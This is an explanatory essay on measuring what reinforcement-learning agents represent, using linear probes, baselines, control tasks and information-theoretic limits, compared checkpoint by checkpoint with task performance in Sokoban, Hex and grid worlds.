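# Comparing what a reinforcement-learning agent represents with how well it performs, checkpoint by checkpoint

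## Agents, checkpoints and the question of what a network uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent receives a number after each action it takes in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total it collects over time. In most current work the agent is a neural network. Researchers can save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and measure both how well each one performs the task and what information its internal activity contains. Comparing these measurements across checkpoints is one way to study what an agent has learned.

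In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Suppose a researcher trains an agent on many levels and saves a copy of the network after every million moves until she has fifty copies. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this schedule for a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each copy, the researcher records the share of new levels it solves and how accurately a small separate program, given only the network's internal activity, predicts where the boxes will go later in the level. Both curves start low, climb over the same stretch of training and flatten out at about the same point. This match suggests that the agent plays better because it has come to represent where the boxes will go, but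 does not prove it.

Two curves with the same shape do not establish this conclusion, though it may be true. The conclusion also combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires some vocabulary.

### The parts of an agent

The environment is everything the agent acts on. In Sokoban, it consists of the grid, the boxes and the rules. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ and gets a reward rₜ. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as one attempt at a level. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or more often into a probability for each possible action. In a neural network, the weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine the policy.

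The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from time t onward as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so dawdling costs a little. The value function gives the return to expect, on average, from a given situation if the agent keeps to its present policy. Many agents learn an estimate of it alongside the policy. A plot of return against training time, or of win rate or levels solved, is a performance curve.

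A Sokoban player sees the whole board, but a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it. Because corridors in different places may look identical, the robot needs memory. A recurrent neural network provides this through a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and updates with each observation. The policy and the value estimate then depend on both the current observation oₜ and the hidden state. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes them as π(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ) and V(oₜ, hₜ) for a navigating agent.

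This use of "hidden" is easy to confuse with the environment's hidden state, which consists of the facts the agent cannot observe, such as which corridor it is in. An ideal agent would keep a belief about those facts, meaning a probability distribution over them given everything it has observed and done so far. Murphy notes that computing this belief exactly is usually intractable. Training therefore gives a recurrent network some summary of the past, but whether that summary resembles the belief has to be tested.

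Activations are the numbers a network computes to turn an observation into an action, and they include the hidden state. They change with every observation, whereas the weights stay fixed while a saved agent plays. The memory cells of the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined hold 32 activations for each square of an 8-by-8 grid in each of three layers, which makes 6,144 unlabelled numbers at any moment.

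A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Loading it restores the agent as it was then, so a researcher can let it play, record its activations, and do the same with the copy from a million moves later. The checkpoint contains no activations, so the researcher has to run the agent on a set of situations to get them, and the choice of situations affects the measurements.

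### How reward shapes activations that nobody labelled

Nobody tells a reinforcement-learning agent which action was correct, let alone what to compute on the way to it. One common family of methods, policy gradient, treats the expected return as a function of the weights and repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that raises it. In a simple version with a learned value estimate, each action the agent took changes the weights θ in proportion to

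(Gₜ − V(oₜ, hₜ)) × ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ).

The term in brackets is the return that followed the action minus the value estimate's prediction of it. The other factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. The action becomes more likely in that situation if the return was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

Training adjusts the weights in every layer. Suppose two boards call for different pushes but produce nearly identical activations in the last layer. The policy cannot treat them differently, so the agent will choose badly on at least one of them and lose reward. Training therefore favours weight changes that move the two sets of activations apart, because those changes raise the return. Over millions of moves, the activations come to distinguish boards in ways that raise the return, even though no one labelled a board "this box is stuck".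 *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) makes a similar point about image classifiers, which is that the training objective applies directly only to the last layer and any order in the middle layers is a by-product.

Reward only loosely constrains what a network represents, however. It puts no pressure on the network to form a distinction that never affects the best action or the expected return, and little pressure to erase one that does no harm. So activations also contain parts of the input that pass straight through, effects of the random starting weights, and quantities that merely correlate with useful ones. Sometimes experimenters do supply labels. In some of the foraging-agent runs in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) also trained the network to output the agent's position and penalised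 the squared error. If a researcher then finds position in such an agent's activations, the labels are partly responsible.

### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. She runs a checkpoint on many boards, records the activations and the correct answer for each board, fits the probe to part of this data and tests it on the rest. The network stays fixed throughout, and Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it.

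A linear probe computes one score for each possible answer k:

lₖ = wₖ · g + bₖ

Here g is the list of activations, wₖ is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. The constant bₖ is optional. The probe picks the answer with the highest score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two activations, g = (2, −1), and weights (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "never", the scores are 2 and −1, and the probe gives "left" a probability of about 95 per cent. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict the direction in which a box will next leave a given square, with five possible answers (up, down, left, right, never). Their smallest probe took the 32 activations at that square as input, so it had only 160 weights to fit.

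The probe is linear because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself. The raw Sokoban board already contains the number of empty targets, and no amount of processing can add information about the board. Training can change the form of that information, in particular whether a single weighted sum is enough to extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The raw file, printed as columns of code, holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture helps someone who needs to run from the lion. A linear probe measures something closer to how usable the information is than to how much is present. The quantity counts as decodable if the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline, such as the same kind of probe given the raw board.

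The quantities are interpretable in the modest sense that people named them before looking for them. Bush and colleagues define a concept as a mapping from boards, or parts of boards, to a fixed set of classes. For example, "number of empty targets" maps every unsolved board to one, two, three or four. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, took their concepts from the human players of Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two open cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to keep the connection.

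A probe tests only for a concept that the researcher chose in advance. If a probe for bridges scores badly, the network may still track connections in some other way that players have no word for. Flat representation curves may simply mean that the researcher chose the wrong concepts.

### Decodable, used, and responsible for the gain

For the Sokoban agent with the two rising curves, calling box routes *decodable* at a checkpoint means that a probe predicts them from the activations better than the baseline does. That comparison does not involve the agent's choice of action. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's use in language research, traces this limitation to the procedure. The researcher trains the network first and the probe afterwards, and the network's own task plays no part in the probe's score.

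The agent *uses* the representation if changing it changes the agent's behaviour in the way the representation's content predicts. If an experimenter overwrites the activations that encode "this box goes right around the wall" with those for "left", the agent should push the box left. Damaging almost any busy part of a network will spoil its play, which shows that the part does something but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and ask researchers to state beforehand which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

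The representation is *responsible for the gain* if the agent solved more levels at the thirtieth checkpoint than at the tenth because its representation of box routes had improved. In that case, performance would have risen less, or not at all, if the representation had stayed the same while everything else went on training. An agent can use a representation at both checkpoints and still improve for another reason, such as making fewer slips in carrying out a route it already represented well. Editing the activations of a finished agent tests what that agent uses, and is at best indirect evidence about how the agent improved during training.

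A shop's cash register can store information without using it to calculate a bill. It records the time of every sale, and anyone with access to its memory can decode that time without error. But the amount it charges depends on the prices and the tax rate, so setting the clock back three hours doesn't change what the customer pays. The register does use the time when it prints a receipt, so we need to specify the behaviour when we say that the register uses the time. It uses the tax rate to calculate bills, since changing the rate changes every bill by a predictable amount. Even so, the tax rate need not explain a fall in billing errors, because the shop may have bought a better barcode scanner.

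A successful linear probe is a reasonable but inconclusive sign that a network uses a quantity. The next layer typically begins by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it could recover the quantity in the same way as the probe, but it may not compute that particular sum. Belinkov reports that some early users of the method took linear probes to reveal features that a network uses. Decodability is also a weak standard. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that even a random set of features, if it is rich enough, permits a linear readout of almost any smoothly varying quantity.

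*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other evidence, such as interventions, must then confirm. *The Objective Decides* (2026), a study of networks that predict physical systems, goes further and advises researchers to report a causal measurement instead of a decoding score when the question is what a network uses.

### Why the return is not enough

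A performance curve doesn't show what an agent has learned, because different policies can earn the same return. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version of the platform game CoinRun in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every training level, so no performance curve from those levels can distinguish them. When the experimenters moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to run right, usually ignoring the coin.

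People who study agents closely often complain about learning curves. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that they reveal little about how an agent learns, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly say that reward curves reveal little about how agents solve structured tasks. Predicting how an agent will behave when conditions change requires other evidence, and the agent's activations are an obvious place to look.

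Examining a network's internals can also mislead. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use the opponent's paddle to decide how to move and play worse when it stops moving as usual. Maps of the image regions that matter to such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent appear to play as intended. A probe trained to predict the ball's height in ordinary games could mislead in the same way, because it might score well by reading activations that encode only the opponent's paddle.

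## How representation and performance are measured at each checkpoint

To draw the two curves, a researcher repeats one set of measurements on every saved copy of the agent. For box routes in Sokoban, the work goes like this:

1. Define the quantity and its possible values, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square.
2. Decide which checkpoints to measure.
3. Load a checkpoint, run it on a set of levels and record its activations.
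4. Label every recorded situation with the correct value.
5. Fit a probe on some of the episodes and test it on the others.
6. Set the probe's score against one or more baselines.
7. Measure how well the same checkpoint performs the task.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for the other checkpoints and plot both results against training time.

Most of these steps involve a choice that can bend a curve while the network's representation stays the same, or hide a real change.

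### Checkpoints, layers and test episodes

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what the plot can show. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent for 250 million moves but took all fifty checkpoints from the first 50 million, when the representation mostly forms. The plot therefore leaves out the last four fifths of training. Some improvement must have happened in that period, because probes scored somewhat higher on the finished agent. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, spread forty checkpoints evenly over the training of agents that explore small grid worlds with hidden rules, and repeated each training run ten times from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues fitted five probes to each dataset, but all on one agent. The spread between those probes shows how much the score depends on the probe's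 starting weights, but not whether a second agent would develop in the same way.

The researcher also has to choose a layer. If she fits a probe to every layer and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck, and the chosen layer may change from one checkpoint to the next. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) excluded one of their own earlier plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. It is safer to fix the layer in advance or choose it on a third set of data. Nasir and colleagues probed two places in each network, the encoding of the current observation that enters the memory and the vector that comes out of it. If probes can read a quantity only from the memory's output, that quantity depends on the memory.

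Consecutive boards in a Sokoban episode are nearly identical. If a random split puts one board in the fitting data and the next in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the episode, so each episode should go entirely into one set or the other. This can still be too weak when several episodes share a level. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which studies whether a language-model agent's activations predict that it will fail, keeps all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split.

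### Scores when some answers are much commoner than others

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Most Sokoban levels have many squares that the agent never steps on, so a probe can be right most of the time by always predicting "never".

The F1 score handles this one class at a time. Precision is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe finds. F1 combines them as

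F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. When Bush and colleagues gave a probe only the raw contents of one square and asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, the probe reached an F1 of 0.90 on "never", 0.23 on "right" and zero on the other three directions. Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.23, although it is usually right.

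For questions with two possible answers, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however the cases are split between the two classes.

A third option rescales accuracy. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses

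recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. Recovery is 0 for a probe that does no better than this and 1 for a perfect probe. With an accuracy of 0.80, recovery is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 if the majority class makes up half of the data, but only 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 if it makes up three quarters.

Accuracy should be compared with the majority-class share at each checkpoint, because the balance of classes shifts as the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 during training while the majority class grows from 0.50 to 0.75 of the data. Recovery, which is accuracy's gain over the majority-class share divided by the largest possible gain, is 0.60 at both ends, so the whole rise in accuracy may come from the change in class balance. The recovery curve becomes jumpy when the majority class is very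 large. At a majority share of 0.98, an increase in accuracy of half a percentage point raises recovery by 0.25.

The same idea works for continuous quantities such as position. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, divides the probe's error by the error of a probe fitted to shuffled targets, and reports 1 minus the result. Recovery has the same form, since it equals 1 − (1 − accuracy)/(1 − majority).

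All of these scores have a maximum, and a representation curve may flatten only because it has reached it. Probes on two checkpoints can both reach 99 per cent accuracy even if one needs a hundred training examples and the other needs ten thousand. Nasir and colleagues therefore also measure description length. They fit the probe on the first 0.2 per cent of the data, count the bits needed to transmit the labels of the next portion using the probe's predictions, refit on all the data so far, and continue with portions that double in size. The total number of bits is smaller when the probe becomes accurate after fewer examples. They then take the number of bits needed when all answers are treated as equally likely and divide it by this total, so a higher score means that the quantity is easier to extract. This score can keep rising long after accuracy has stopped improving.

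### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's score means little without a baseline for what a probe could achieve without the trained network. The crudest baseline is always guessing the most common class. Even the level of chance is debatable. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, a language model read a list of six names, each paired with a task, and then had to recall the task for one name. Guessing among all 25 possible tasks succeeds 4 per cent of the time, while guessing among the six in the list succeeds 17 per cent of the time. The same probe result was 9.6 times the first figure and 2.3 times the second, which is stricter and which they treat as their main baseline.

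For an agent with memory, a probe on the current raw observation is too weak a baseline, because a probe on the agent's internal state will outperform it if that state retains any useful trace of the past. A probe on a window of recent observations is a fairer baseline. An untrained network of the same design is also useful, and it is already available as the checkpoint at step zero. A recurrent network with random weights still carries some mixture of recent inputs forward, and a probe may extract a surprising amount from it, so only the improvement over this network can be due to training.

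None of these baselines shows whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe itself. A probe with many weights can memorise an arbitrary table of answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, which keeps the inputs but gives them meaningless labels. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each distinct word one random part of speech, used wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. A probe with 0.90 on the real task and 0.85 on the control has a selectivity of 0.05, and most of its success could be memorisation. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a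 survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the standard check.

The control has to keep the information in the input but remove its meaning in the game. For the board game Hex, Lovering and colleagues kept the labels but scrambled the boards by moving the contents of each cell to another cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. This loses no information, but the resulting patterns mean nothing in Hex, so what the network learned about the game should not help the probe. One drawback is that the network was not trained on boards like these.

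Many quantities change steadily over an episode, so a probe for how close the agent is to finishing can do well by detecting only how much time has passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the success of an experiment depended on how far along a chain of reasoning the experimenters had taken an internal state. The paper uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves everything that position alone could predict. The probes' AUC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so the probes used information besides position. Agent researchers could use both controls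 with the time step in place of the position.

Selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method whose selectivity was low because it scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one, although other tests suggested that the method itself contributed little. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network's activations can't help predict a control task's random labels. They can if they preserve the identity of each word, since the label depends on the word. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network retains a lot of detail.

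The other reason is that a probe with high selectivity can still rely on a misleading cue. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control network for task progress, meaning the fraction of the task still to go. Even large probes did far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Their linear probe had an R² of 0.95, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation. But its output hardly changed when they kept the camera images the same and changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple there. The probe was probably estimating progress from the images, regardless of the instruction. A probe retrained on altered instructions did respond to them, with an R² of 0.33. I would trust this second probe more as a measure of progress on the instructed task, despite its lower R².

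### Refitted and frozen probes

Fitting a new linear probe to each checkpoint tests whether the information is present there in any linear form. A researcher can instead fit a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others, to test whether they represent the information in the same form as that checkpoint.

Refitted and frozen probes can give quite different curves. Ravulapalli and Chadha applied both to a language model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both probes started at an accuracy of 0.864, but the refitted one fell to 0.792 and the frozen one to 0.714. About half of the frozen probe's loss therefore came from a change in how the model encoded the information, and the rest came from the information becoming harder to read.

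The way a network encodes information can change quickly during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear correction, fitted without labels on pairs of activations from the old and new networks, restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information had survived. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), by contrast, a probe from step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. That probe predicted whether a language model would succeed on test questions, and this prediction may depend on coarser and more stable features.

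Fitting a probe to the last checkpoint and applying it unchanged to earlier ones is especially risky. Its score will tend to rise towards the end of training simply because the later networks resemble the one it was fitted to. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint is the better default for finding when a quantity becomes decodable, and the frozen probe's curve is a useful addition.

### Visitation effects

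Step 3 doesn't specify how the situations are chosen. If each checkpoint plays its own episodes, the probe's data change along with the agent. In Sokoban, a weak agent is often next to stuck boxes, while a strong one moves through tidy, half-solved boards. The probe's score may rise because the strong agent's boards are easier to predict, which is a visitation effect.

Allchin measured how much probing agents on their own play distorts the results. His agents influence a hidden automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agents see the symbols but never the state. In one task, the state is the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by five. Probe recovery for that task was 0.48 on the agents' own play and 0.26 on random play. Across a larger set of 153 automata, the agents' own play reached at least 93 per cent of the states on average, so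 the distortion came mainly from how often they visited each state.

A fixed dataset removes this effect because every checkpoint is tested on the same situations. Lovering and colleagues built 2,500 boards for each Hex concept by placing the pattern on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. For the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's own pieces, so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. However, such boards may be unrealistic and never occur when the agent plays. For an agent with memory, the dataset has to contain whole histories, and a strong agent may respond oddly to a history full of moves it would never make. Running both kinds of test, as Allchin did, shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

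### When the label is the agent's own future

The direction in which a box will next leave a square depends on what the agent does, so the correct labels change at every checkpoint. Bush and colleagues therefore refitted their probes on each checkpoint's own play. Refitting keeps the labels correct, but the best possible probe score still changes between checkpoints. If an early agent picks one of four directions at random, no probe can predict its next move more than a quarter of the time on average, even with full access to the network. As training makes the agent more decisive, the best possible score rises, and the representation curve can rise with it even if the network represents no more about the future than before.

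Some evidence suggests that agents' behaviour becomes easier to describe during training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) fitted logical rules to agents' behaviour and found that the rules matched it better as training went on, though the improvement was larger for some actions than for others.

A researcher can estimate how much the agent's randomness affects the labels by running a checkpoint twice from the same position and counting how often the two futures agree. Making the agent always take its most probable action removes this randomness, although an untrained network's choices may still vary haphazardly from board to board. The researcher can also use labels that do not depend on the agent, such as the route a Sokoban-solving program finds, but this tests whether the agent represents what it should do rather than what it will do.

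### Measuring performance

Raw return is the obvious measure of performance because training raises it directly, but it can mix several abilities, such as how often the agent succeeds and how quickly. In the grid worlds of Nasir and colleagues, success at step t of a 243-step episode earns 1 − 0.9t/243. An average return of about 0.5 could come from an agent that always succeeds at step 135, or from one that succeeds at step 27 in 56 per cent of episodes and fails in the rest. Raw return may also level off because the agent has reached the task's maximum, which is hard to detect if that maximum is unknown.

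Where the best achievable return can be calculated, the agent's return can be divided by it. In one of Allchin's tasks, symbols arrive one at a time and the agent earns 1 if the final number of ones is even. The agent chooses each symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the symbol is random. A perfect agent always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it doesn't, so the best achievable average is 0.75. Random play wins half the time and scores 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. Because a score that high can reflect no skill, the plot should show the random-play level as well as the maximum.

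In games between two players, researchers often use Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a number. A player with rating A should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

against an opponent with rating B, so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76 per cent. The rating depends on the opponents. If an agent and all its rivals improve at the same pace, it keeps winning half of its games and its rating stays flat while its play gets better. If the opponents are fixed but weak, the agent soon wins nearly every game, and further progress hardly registers: a lead of 800 points means losing one game in a hundred, and a lead of 1,000 means losing one in about three hundred. An agent can also gain points by exploiting a habit of its recent rivals without becoming stronger against anyone else. A fixed panel of opponents of varied strength avoids most of this.

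All of these measures cover the whole task, whereas a probe concerns one quantity, so a behavioural test is a closer match for a probe. For each of their Hex patterns that help a player connect, Lovering and colleagues built a hundred boards on which the agent loses unless it makes the reply that the pattern calls for. They acknowledge that on every board the agent has to block an opponent who is about to win. An agent could therefore pass partly through a general skill at blocking. Bush and colleagues tested for planning by counting how many more levels the agent solved if they made it stand still for the first five steps, which gave it time to compute.

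An agent's score on a behavioural test can level off at 100 per cent while the agent keeps improving elsewhere. The score can also level off well below that because the agent has no reason to pass. In Hex, a dead cell is one that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. Playing there wastes a move, but an agent that is already certain to win loses nothing by it, and the Hex agent never stopped doing so entirely. Its score on that test is therefore weak evidence of whether it could recognise a dead cell.

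Plots can also mislead, because almost any two rising curves will appear to match if each has its own vertical axis, stretched to fill the graph. Which curve appears to rise first depends on the threshold used to define a rise. Lovering and colleagues counted a 5 per cent increase over the starting value as the first improvement. A noisy curve may cross such a threshold early by chance.

### Following a network without separate probes

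With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher need not choose a quantity in advance. The autoencoder learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, which people then try to interpret. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint number their features arbitrarily, so feature 12 in one has no connection with feature 12 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead pooled activations from all checkpoints of a language model, trained one autoencoder on them, froze it and used it to describe every checkpoint. They then measured the drift of each feature f as

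Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

the feature's average activity at the last checkpoint minus its average at the start. They also recorded the firing rate, the share of examples on which the feature is active at all. The two can diverge. A feature with strength 2 on a tenth of the examples has the same average as one with strength 0.4 on half of them. Since the directions are fixed, the method shares a limitation with frozen probes: if the network moves some content to a new direction, one feature falls and another rises although the network has gained and lost nothing.

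Similarity measures need no features either. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers or two checkpoints on the same inputs. For each network, the researcher makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, using the dot product, and centres its rows and columns around zero. With the centred tables K′ and L′ treated as long lists of numbers,

CKA = (K′ · L′) / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖),

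which is 1 when the tables have the same pattern and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Rotating all the activations leaves CKA unchanged, though it can ruin a frozen probe.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used CKA to compare the representations of image classifiers at many pairs of points in training. The resulting maps show periods when a layer changes little, separated by faster transitions. A similar map for an agent could show whether its representation was still changing after the return had levelled off, but not which quantity had changed. Sharon and Dar also measured how much linear probes from different points in training agree on the classes of the inputs, a measure of similarity that depends on a particular set of labels.

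## Why the two curves can rise and level off together

Even when both curves are measured carefully, they may rise over the same checkpoints for several reasons. The agent may need the represented information to earn its return. The same weight updates may improve the two scores separately, or a better agent may reach situations in which both scores are higher. A better representation may also lead to better training data, which improves the representation further. Several of these mechanisms can operate in one training run, but they should produce different results when an experimenter intervenes on the agent or its data.

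### Returns that require information

Suppose an agent sees a cue, "left" or "right" with equal probability, and then walks down a corridor where the cue is no longer visible. At the end it picks one of two arms, and gets a reward of 1 if the arm matches the cue and 0 otherwise. If the agent retains no information about the cue, it will choose the correct arm half the time on average, however well it has learned to walk.

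Information theory gives the least the agent must know about the cue to do better. The binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Call the cue C and the chosen arm A, and let p be the probability that they match. An observer who knows nothing has one bit of uncertainty about C. Once she sees A, she only needs to learn whether the choice was correct to work out C, so at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between cue and choice is therefore

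I(C; A) ≥ 1 − H(p).

The agent's choice depends on the cue only through its memory and what it sees at the junction. Processing cannot add information about the cue, so these together must carry at least 1 − H(p) bits about it, which is about 0.19 bits for p = 0.75, 0.53 for p = 0.9 and 0.92 for p = 0.99. This minimum grows slowly at first and steeply later, so the two curves need not have the same shape even if the agent uses every bit it has.

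Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove a more general limit for robots. For a one-step task with bounded reward, the limit depends on how much information the robot's sensor provides and the best reward the robot could earn without the sensor. If the cue is fair and memory takes the place of the sensor, the limit reduces to the formula above. Some tasks need very little information because an agent can already do well without any. If the cue is "left" nine times out of ten, an agent that always goes left succeeds 90 per cent of the time without remembering anything. To reach 95 per cent, it needs at least H(0.9) − H(0.95), or about 0.18 bits. With a fair cue, the same success rate needs at least 0.71 bits.

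An agent that holds the full bit in memory can still perform badly. It may choose at random because its output layer ignores that part of the memory, or it may choose the wrong arm every time, which also requires a full bit.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which trained agents walk down a corridor to a fork and must go up or down to reach a given goal. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, which an agent can discover only by trying an arm. One recurrent agent also received its own previous action as input. When it returned to the fork after trying an arm, a linear probe of its memory identified whether the controls were swapped with an accuracy of 1.00, averaged over eight training runs. Yet the agent reached the goal in 78 per cent of episodes. A recurrent agent told at the start whether the controls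 were swapped also scored 78 per cent, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

Yamin and colleagues also prove a version of the information requirement that applies directly to memory. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place, and no single action is good in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must then arrive at that place with different memories. The theorem measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and shows that it is at least

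1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g).

Each environment has its own η. ε is how much less return the agent gets than the best possible agent, ρ is a lower bound on the chance that a near-optimal agent reaches the place, γᵗ is the discount by the time it gets there, and g is the return lost by taking a wrong action. In the cue-and-arm task with almost no discounting, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time for each cue has η ≈ 0.1 in both environments, so the distance is at least about 0.8. An ideal guesser with access to the memory could then name the cue at least 90 per cent of the time. This also follows without the theorem, because the agent's own choice is already a guess with that accuracy.

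The agent must always have access to at least as much information as its return requires. If an agent picks the right arm 99 per cent of the time and a probe finds only 0.3 bits about the cue, the probe has missed some information, which may be in another layer, in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or outside the network. For example, an agent that walks along the left wall after a "left" cue and the right wall after a "right" cue can read the answer from its position at the junction, so erasing the cue from its memory at that point would not reduce its success. Of the explanations for the matching curves, only this one predicts that erasing every trace of the cue, including the position, must bring success down to one half.

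### World models that can be recovered from a policy

The cue is one fact about one episode, but two theorems extend the argument to knowledge of how the whole environment works. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that capable agents must contain world models.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision. Researchers then alter the environment, for example by fixing a variable, and tell the agent what they altered. Suppose the agent's expected reward stays within δ of the best possible under every mixture of such alterations. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The model covers every variable that affects the reward, and its error grows in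 proportion to δ when δ is small.

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. In a simplified example, the agent bets on whether a machine will fail, which normally happens with unknown probability θ. A researcher tells the agent that she will force a failure with probability q and otherwise leave the machine alone, so the overall probability of failure becomes q + (1 − q)θ. A good agent changes its bet from "no" to "yes" when this probability passes one half, so if it switches at q = 0.375, θ must be 0.2. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls this the switch-point trick and describes the proof as repeated use of it.

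The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a diagnosis or a classification, but not for ordinary reinforcement learning, where each action changes what comes next. Richens and Everitt expect that the assumption can be dropped, and Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequential decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that do act over many steps. The agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, can get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability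 P of each transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501.

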